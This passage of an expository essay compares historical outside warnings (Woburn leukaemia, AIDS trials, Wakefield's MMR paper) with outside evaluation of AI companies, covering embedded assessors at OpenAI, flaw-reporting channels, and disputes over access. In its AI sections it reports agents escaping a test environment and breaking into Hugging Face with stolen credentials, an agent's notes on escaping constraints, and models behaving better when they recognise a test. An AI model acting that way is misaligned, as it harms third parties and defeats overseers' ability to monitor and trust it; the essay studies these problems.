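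The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the study together with criticism from other specialists. In *Comment*, the Harvard epidemiologist Brian MacMahon (1986) accepted that there was a cluster but not that the water had caused it. He argued that if it had, an estimate of how much well water each child received should have predicted leukaemia better than whether the child had received any, but it did slightly worse. After 1979 most new cases appeared in West Woburn, which had never received the water. He also objected that members of the residents' group had helped to train the interviewers, and that some of the volunteers were suing over the contamination.

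Ross Prentice, a biostatistician in Seattle, showed how little data the result relied on. The chance of seeing so strong a link by luck was 6% using the detailed measure of exposure, and leaving out one child raised it to 42%. He called the evidence for leukaemia "suggestive, but not strong".

The state health department investigated again, using a better model of where the water had flowed. Costas, Knorr and Condon (2002), in *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts*, counted 21 cases by 1986, against an expected 5.52, and compared 19 of the children with 37 healthy ones. They estimated that exposure during the mother's pregnancy multiplied the odds of leukaemia by 8.33. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight reduction in risk to a very large increase. The risk did rise significantly with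 the amount of contaminated water available during pregnancy. They found no link with exposure after birth, which is hard to reconcile with the Harvard finding, because Lagakos and his colleagues had measured exposure over the child's own lifetime.

Outside reviewers thought the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's draft conclusions overstated the evidence in the residents' favour. According to the department's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997), the draft conclusions "may have been too strong" for so few cases, and the department revised them.

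The cluster could have been chance, even though the probability of 21 or more cases where 5.52 are expected is about 1 in 2.5 million for a town picked in advance. The United States has tens of thousands of towns and dozens of kinds of cancer, so people have millions of opportunities to notice such a coincidence. The polluted wells make coincidence less likely. So does the return to normal rates after 1986, including eight years without a new case, although a chance cluster would also have faded.

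Anderson was right that something was wrong with the water, and the residents were right that too many children were ill. Whether the water caused the leukaemia remains uncertain. In 2012 WHO's cancer agency classed trichloroethylene as a cause of human cancer, but mainly on evidence about kidney tumours, which left the question about leukaemia open. The town did not need to answer that question before closing the wells, because industrial solvents do not belong in drinking water.

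### AIDS activists and the design of trials

In the 1980s, patients with AIDS had no effective treatment and often little time to live. Many wanted experimental drugs, which they could usually get only by joining a clinical trial. To keep trials "clean", researchers gave one group the drug and the other a placebo, and excluded people who took other medicines, so that any difference between the groups would come from the drug.

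Some desperate patients broke the trial rules by lying about their other medicines, having their capsules analysed to see whether they were getting the placebo, or sharing pills with other participants. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%, but 40% of the placebo group secretly take it. Deaths in that group fall to 16%, and the measured benefit shrinks from ten percentage points to six. Researchers would then need about two and a half times as many patients to detect it.

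*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists in groups such as ACT UP taught themselves virology and statistics from journals and conferences until researchers could no longer dismiss them. The activists argued that trials should admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Patients would then have less reason to break the trial rules, they said, and the results would apply to patients as they actually lived. Some statisticians already favoured such trials, so the activists had allies inside the profession.

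Knowledge, noisy protests, and researchers' need for trial volunteers from their communities all helped AIDS activists get a hearing. By the early 1990s they sat on the committees that planned government AIDS research, trials had become less restrictive, and regulators had opened ways for patients to get promising drugs before full approval.

They also had a claim to be heard that didn't depend on expertise. Martin Delaney, a leading activist in San Francisco, had earlier joined a drug trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. He thought it a fair deal and wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth running, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*.

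Critics worried that faster access would put drugs on the market before anyone knew whether they worked, and some activists came to agree. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, opposed quick approval of the drug saquinavir without a larger trial, and other activists were furious. Epstein also found tension over who spoke for patients. The activists who mastered the science were mostly educated white gay men, although AIDS also affected many women, drug users and poor people. As these activists became experts, they grew closer to the researchers and more distant from the rest of their movement.

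### Twelve children and the MMR vaccine

Andrew Wakefield got attention easily. He was a bowel researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and *The Lancet*, one of the world's leading medical journals, published his paper in February 1998. The paper, *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998), described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of the problems to the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

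The paper had no comparison group and stated that it had not proved a link. But at a press conference, Wakefield recommended separate vaccines in place of MMR. His audience had recently heard false assurances that beef was safe.

Twelve cases could not support his advice. Children in Britain received MMR early in their second year, about when parents often notice the first signs of autism. Suppose that the vaccine has no effect and that 1 child in 500 shows those signs in the twelve months after vaccination. Of 600,000 vaccinated children, 1,200 would show signs within the year, about 100 of them within the first month. Those 100 children's alarmed parents could truthfully report that the signs appeared soon after the vaccine, and a doctor known for his interest in MMR could easily meet twelve such families.

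The claim was still worth checking, since a real effect could have harmed thousands of children and Denmark already kept usable records. *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Madsen, Hviid and colleagues, 2002) followed 537,303 Danish children. Vaccinated children had 0.92 times the autism risk of unvaccinated children, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) followed another 657,461 and found a ratio of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. About 1% of those children had autism, so even the top of that range would mean roughly two extra cases per 10,000 children.

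Stopping vaccination during the studies was a separate decision, and it did much more harm. MMR uptake in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003, and measles began to spread again.

Ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in February 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council found that it had misdescribed how the children were chosen. The council struck Wakefield off the medical register that May. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000. *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011) compared the paper with the children's records and found that it misreported all twelve cases.

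### What set the useful warnings apart

Credentials would have been a poor guide to which of these people were right. Anderson had none, while Wakefield had a hospital post and had published in a famous journal. Collins and Evans's test of relevant experience is little better, because Wakefield was a specialist in bowel disease.

The quality of the data was a better guide. The Woburn residents supplied names, addresses and diagnoses, which the state could compare with hospital records. AIDS researchers could ask their own patients whether they were taking other drugs. Wakefield's readers had twelve anonymous summaries, and a journalist and an official inquiry took years to uncover the facts behind them.

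Sometimes, though, outsiders cannot offer checkable data because an institution holds it. Lacey had no access to infected carcasses. Public Health Watch (2025) reported that Texas withheld cancer data after a study of 65 census tracts had found more than 300 leukaemia cases, against an expected 100. An epidemiologist at Emory University said the result was either a systematic error or a reason to mobilise the whole state, but residents could not find out which without the data.

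Both sides may also have incomplete records. In Piatt County, Illinois, a resident named McClain has been collecting cases of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, since 2023, and state health officials say rates are within the expected range. CU-CitizenAccess' *Despite local concerns, Illinois health officials say Piatt County glioblastoma rates remain* (2026) reports that her list includes people who later moved out of state. A local count could miss people who fell ill after leaving, but adding them without also counting those who moved away and stayed healthy would exaggerate the rate.

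A stated mechanism is useful mainly because it gives people something more to test. Anderson suspected the water, which a chemist could have tested for solvents years earlier. Wakefield proposed a more elaborate, scientific-sounding mechanism, in which measles virus from the vaccine inflamed the bowel and let harmful substances reach the brain, but it failed when researchers tested it. Hornig, Briese and colleagues (2008), in *Lack of Association between Measles Virus Vaccine and Autism with Enteropathy*, had laboratories examine bowel samples without knowing which children had autism. The laboratories found traces of the virus in one child with autism and one without. The lack of a known mechanism is even weaker evidence of whether a warning is right. MacMahon counted it against the Woburn residents that no contaminant in the wells was known to cause leukaemia, but nobody knows the mechanism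 of a newly discovered hazard at first.

The cases differed most in how people responded to tests that could prove them wrong. Anderson and Young took their suspicion to statisticians who could have refuted it. Deer reported that Wakefield's university offered to support a study of up to 150 children, and that Wakefield never carried it out. But people may have good reasons to refuse a particular test, such as a fear that the investigators work for the accused company. Others welcome every test and then explain away each result, so it helps to ask them beforehand which result would change their minds.

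Three well-known disputes cannot show how reliable these signs are, especially when their outcomes are already known. A fair test would score hundreds of ordinary warnings for checkable data, mechanism and openness before anyone investigated them, then compare the scores with the results. Until then, the signs are better for deciding which warnings to check first than for deciding which to ignore.

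## What outside assessors of AI may see and publish

Richard Lacey could not do his own research on mad cow disease because the agriculture ministry controlled the infected carcasses. Critics of AI companies have a similar problem because the company holds the model, its training records, the logs of how staff use it and the list of things that have gone wrong. A critic who disputes a risk rating without seeing any of this may be right, but the company can truthfully answer that the critic has not seen the evidence.

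In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. OpenAI's first agreements gave evaluators much less than its chief executive had promised, and by December the company was arguing in public with one of the evaluators.

### What each level of access can check

Anyone can test a released model by using it, and this is enough to show that the model does something it shouldn't. If a hobbyist gets working instructions for a weapon from a chatbot, the developer cannot use internal records to refute her. But an ordinary user cannot show that the model would never give such instructions.

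Established evaluators often get a finished model shortly before its release, sometimes with its safety filters off. Some have had less than a week with it, and others more than 20 working days. Evaluators with "black-box" access can see only the model's inputs and outputs. "White-box" access lets them study its inner workings, and "grey-box" access lies in between. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for studying a model's inner workings because an evaluator who understands why a model behaves well can be more confident that it is safe.

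Even a thorough test of a finished model can miss serious risks, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. A model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. And some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it.

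A good test can be nearly useless if the model recognises it. If there is a 10% chance that a model would secretly work against its developer, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of such models lowers that chance to about 1%. But if such a model would recognise the test four times out of five and behave well, the test would catch it only 18% of the time, and a clean result would leave the chance above 8%.

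Assessors who work inside the company can look at more than test results. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal any attempt. An assessor with only the finished model can test for subversion, but needs the company's records to learn what happened in training and internal use.

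| Level of access | What the assessor sees | What the assessor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product | Whether its safeguards fail on a given request | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Testing a finished model | The model itself, often before release | What the model is able to do | What it did during training or inside the company |
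| Looking inside a model | Its inner workings or its unedited reasoning | Whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test | Whether the company's monitors would catch it |
| Working inside the company | Training records, earlier versions, logs and staff | Whether the company's account of its own conduct is true | Whatever the company withholds |

Outside assessors need competence as well as access. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, but argues that outside evaluators can specialise in detecting scheming and apply what they learn to several developers.

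### The Hugging Face incident and the September pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information to help them with a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

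Apollo argues that no test of a finished model would have prevented the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in saying so, but the known facts support it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. An outsider who tested the public version would have learned little about the missing safeguards or the weak monitoring.

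Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported embedding outside evaluators.

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard. A company's head of safety can see much more than a new engineer, and neither may normally publish what they see. An evaluator with less access than either, but with the right to publish, could do more for the public.

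On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations tried to make the promise more precise in the open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. They did not pass judgement on any model. They asked companies to meet five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators should control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Variety.** Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
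- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, and to speak freely to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need secure funding and protection from lawsuits if their conclusions are unflattering.
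- **Access.** They should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see and be able to talk to staff one-to-one.

The signatories disagree about much else. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of catastrophe; Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype; and Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on racial and gender bias in AI. People who think the danger is greater than companies admit and those who think it is exaggerated both need the evidence to make their case. Some signatories would also benefit directly because they work for evaluators, such as METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, that would do the embedded work.

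OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound, whether its staff followed the conditions in those cases, and whether its training methods reward deception. Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and they can request redactions.

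### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each side said.

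OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but did not describe them. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News, OpenAI on 9 October called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

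The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it fired her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

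OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be accurate. If Korbak told METR something that company rules did not let him share, OpenAI could have dismissed him over his contact with METR rather than for raising a safety concern. The question would then be whether the rules allowed him to do the job OpenAI had given him, which outsiders cannot answer without knowing what he shared. OpenAI may have sound legal or privacy reasons for not publishing its evidence, but a company that had used a minor breach as a pretext to remove awkward employees would also withhold it.

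The three warned that the abrupt dismissals were "chilling" OpenAI's open culture and that colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but the worry is reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Outside assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look. If employees know that a colleague may have been dismissed for talking to an assessor, but don't know what he did wrong, they will probably say less than the rules allow.

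The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. It did give auditors less access than Altman had promised, but nobody has shown that the dismissals were the reason.

### Four agreements in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

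| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access; a further test of the monitors is planned |
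| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to monitor and debug their training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but it can also teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

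Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which may still make the models safer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits on the pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. Transluce gives its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

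The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a serious restriction because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a company test, not a public product. If Transluce finds something similar, the committee will know about it, but the public may not.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also allows OpenAI to keep a true but awkward statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it, if no other evidence supports it. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know about the gap.

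Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee is unlikely to speak up on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

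These terms fall well short of what the open letter's signatories wanted: candid, direct conversations with relevant staff and a short list of grounds for redaction. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded assessor sees.

OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone, and all four organisations will see material that outside testers normally cannot. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge.

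### "One part of one model's training"

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

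Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope, so they may have been describing different things. Outsiders can compare both statements with OpenAI's November announcement. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and researchers who could explain them. The word "selected" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, but "models" is plural. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was narrower than what OpenAI had announced for the first stage. If OpenAI planned to widen the access later, Meinke's complaint was premature.

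A narrow assessment can still be good. METR's first task also concerns a single training run, and METR can reach a sound conclusion about it. Apollo's four claims are harder to assess because they cover training, testing, internal use and the detection of suspicious reasoning. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

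A narrow search that finds no problem would be weak evidence that none exists. If there is a 10% chance that training rewarded subversion at one of ten equally likely stages, perfectly checking one stage and finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 9%. A company could still truthfully announce that an independent evaluator had found no evidence of subversion.

The public heard about the dispute while there was still time to change the scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo had signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement, readers of its final reports might never have learned how much it had asked to see.

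### When secrecy is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Everyone with deep access is another possible route for theft, and a thief could use a stolen model without any safeguards. Details of how a company monitors its agents could help people, or future models, evade that monitoring. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and conversation logs contain customers' private information. Companies also need time to fix a weakness before an evaluator publishes it.

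Evaluators, like developers, have information to keep private, because a developer that sees the questions in a private test can train its next model to pass it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluation has to protect both sides' information.

When material is too sensitive to publish, an independent assessor can sometimes examine it and publish only the conclusion. Readers then cannot check the reasoning, so they must judge the assessor by its reputation and independence, much as they would otherwise have judged the company. This is better than relying on the company only if the assessor would publish a negative conclusion and the company could not stop it.

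Redactions can weaken a favourable report even if every sentence in it is true. If a danger is 10% likely to be real and an assessor would find it 80% of the time, a report of no findings lowers the chance to about 2%. But if the company would remove half of all bad findings without saying so, readers would see a bad finding only 40% of the time when the danger was real, and a clean report would lower the chance only to about 6%. If the assessor marks each redaction and explains how it affects the conclusions, readers can tell a clean report from a censored one.

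For the same reason, redacting details does less damage than redacting a conclusion. OpenAI can reasonably hide the code of a monitoring system while allowing an assessor to say that the system misses many attacks. Apollo's terms partly reflect this distinction, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding, and a company can easily dispute a critical finding that has no evidence. Transluce's ban is harder to defend because it covers conclusions as well as technical details. Delaying publication until the model's release would protect most commercial secrets, but it would not help with models that the company never releases.

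Embedded access could also disadvantage critics who don't have it. OpenAI chose the four organisations and must approve Transluce's individual staff. Once a few approved assessors have seen the records, a company can tell other critics that the people who know the facts are satisfied. Access would then become a new credential for boundary-work. The letter's signatories anticipated part of this problem and asked that embedded evaluation supplement, not replace, public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

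## What companies and governments do with outside findings

An outsider who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model usually cannot fix it. The developer or a government has to receive the finding, accept it and act on it, and someone should then check that the fix works. The public can seldom follow this whole process, because companies rarely say what they changed in response to a particular finding.

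### Where to send a report

A hobbyist who gets weapon instructions from a chatbot and wants to report this must first find the right form. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. Google recognises four kinds of attack that use prompts, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports of only three.

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from developers, security bodies, universities and other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. To fix a flaw, developers need to know which version of a model the reporter used and through which product, but most forms had space only for the model's name. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

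A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. Organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected company. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that sends one report to several recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where organisations would subscribe to topics. Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Sharing reports this widely would speed up repairs, but it would also show more people how to carry out an attack that still works.

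### Why AI flaws are harder to prove

Software companies have about 30 years of experience with outside bug reports. By convention, the finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the bug, and then publishes. The nonprofit MITRE manages a shared catalogue of known bugs and handles disputes about entries.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why this system does not suit AI models. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer may prove little. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of almost no use to the company, but a method for getting any email past the filter is valuable. Other failures are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

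AI flaws can also be hard to reproduce. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 200 attempts, an employee who tries it 20 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing them, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing them. The company may also have changed the model since the hobbyist used it, without telling users. If her prompt later stops working, she cannot tell whether the company fixed the flaw or the failure didn't occur in her new attempts.

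The company usually decides for itself whether a report is valid. Cattell and colleagues point out that an outsider can publish an example that looks damning but reveals no real flaw, and that a company can reject a valid report by citing error rates that nobody outside can check. They propose that developers state in advance what a model is for, and that an independent panel settle disputes. The stated purpose would expand to cover common uses the developer had not foreseen, making it harder for the developer to escape criticism by defining its product narrowly.

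### Protection for testers

People who test a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers to make two voluntary commitments to people who test in good faith and follow established disclosure practices. A legal safe harbour would protect these testers from some legal action, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts.

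The most important condition was that companies should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave them that discretion at the time. Companies have reason to be wary, because a tester and someone planning a poisoning may type the same prompts. An independent judge could look at what the person did next, such as whether they reported the result promptly and kept any poisoning instructions private.

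A company's promise cannot protect testers from criminal law. Someone who checks whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does, whatever their motive. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on such material.

### What happened to 1,120 findings

In the November 2026 Belfer Center study, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public signs that anyone had acted on outside findings published between March 2023 and August 2026.

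| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
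| Of the 211, findings with some documented uptake in policy | 40 (19%) |
| Findings that led to binding action | 1 |

The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard. Companies therefore cannot easily call the standard alarmist. But those frameworks are mostly about catastrophes, so the 211 probably leave out many findings about discrimination and other everyday harms.

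A response counted only if the company documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose an institute finds a way past a model's safeguards, and the developer's next system card mentions only "improved resistance to misuse". The finding would count among the 154 even if the developer had fixed that exact weakness.

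The 86% is therefore not the share of findings that companies ignored. If companies had fixed half of the 154 without announcing it, they would have dealt with about 57% of the significant findings, and the public record would look the same. A company that showed a finding to be mistaken would also count as not responding, because a rebuttal doesn't count as a mitigation. Companies also had only a few months to respond to reports published in the summer of 2026.

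Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. Shortening this to "companies ignore 86% of warnings" would repeat the ministers' mistake over mad cow disease by treating a lack of evidence as proof, in this case proof that companies did nothing. The figure is still a serious criticism of the companies, which could publish a sentence about each fix with little effort. Some of these sentences would need to omit details that could help attackers, but they could still say whether the company had acted.

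The study may also overstate how well companies responded in the other 25 cases, because it relies on the companies' own documentation. A company can announce a new safeguard that does not work.

### When governments act

In June 2026 the US government acted quickly on a warning about a newly released model. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to vetted companies and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to everyone else. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the government about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reports that the administration then imposed export controls on both models and that Anthropic shut off access to them on 12 June. The controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video caption on the page of Crilly's *Security expert* (2026).

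Amazon's tip probably falls outside the Belfer count, which covers published reports from research and evaluation bodies. A hobbyist who reported the same jailbreak would have struggled to get as much attention. The response was fast but not necessarily proportionate, since users lost access to two whole models because of a weakness in the models' safeguards.

Officials also act after an incident. On 4 August, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of American states wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites press reports of earlier red flags. According to these reports, an AI agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems explaining how agents could escape the company's constraints, and tests had revealed cases of disconnected monitoring.

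Some of this information came from unnamed insiders, and a letter does not have the legal force of a court ruling. But state officials can demand records that journalists cannot, so they can check whether the insiders were right.

### Who checks the fix

A developer can stop a reported prompt from working without fixing the weakness behind it. If it trains its model to refuse the exact words a hobbyist reported, a slightly different request may still get the harmful instructions. The fix may also cause new problems, such as making the model refuse harmless chemistry questions.

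*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer document what it did and why, and submit this to an independent verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the fix caused related problems. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report. A business that had built a product on the model would learn how the model performs in that product, but would not see the developer's trade secrets.

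Such retesting would help with the main weakness in the Belfer data, because the oversight body would know about fixes that companies had not announced. The public would benefit only if the verifier or the oversight body published enough to show which problems remained. Assessors to whom OpenAI has given access could also check some fixes, but only within the limits of their agreements.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

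In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic addressed the finding and also criticised those who made it.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's security under the company's programme for outside researchers. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and personnel. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral described the result as a wake-up call for American companies.

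| Anthropic's reply | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. | The finding |
| Anthropic cut off access the same day, and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. | The finding |
| Cathedral overstated what the intrusion means for national security. | The conclusion Cathedral drew |
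| Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done. | Cathedral's conduct |

Anthropic's replies confirm Cathedral's central claim. They also help in judging how important the finding is, because stealing model weights would be far more dangerous than stealing salary records. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that an unnamed Trump administration official still said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Foreign spies may well be able to read the same Slack messages, but the test did not show that they could steal a model.

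Both sides' accounts of how long the attack took may be true. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the outside vendors, so the 12 hours may cover only the route that worked. If so, the figure is accurate but makes Anthropic's defences as a whole look weaker than they were.

Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone other than Cathedral had exploited the weaknesses. By its own account, its monitoring had flagged only some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, so another intruder might have gone unnoticed. A search of old records would have been more reliable than the monitoring once staff knew what to look for, provided the records were complete.

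The intrusion was real even if the complaint about conduct is justified. But the complaint matters somewhat for the repair, because a company that does not know everything a tester did cannot be sure it has closed every route. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the programme's rules and a full record of the test. Under the safe harbour proposal, someone other than the company would judge whether the tester acted in good faith in disputes like this.

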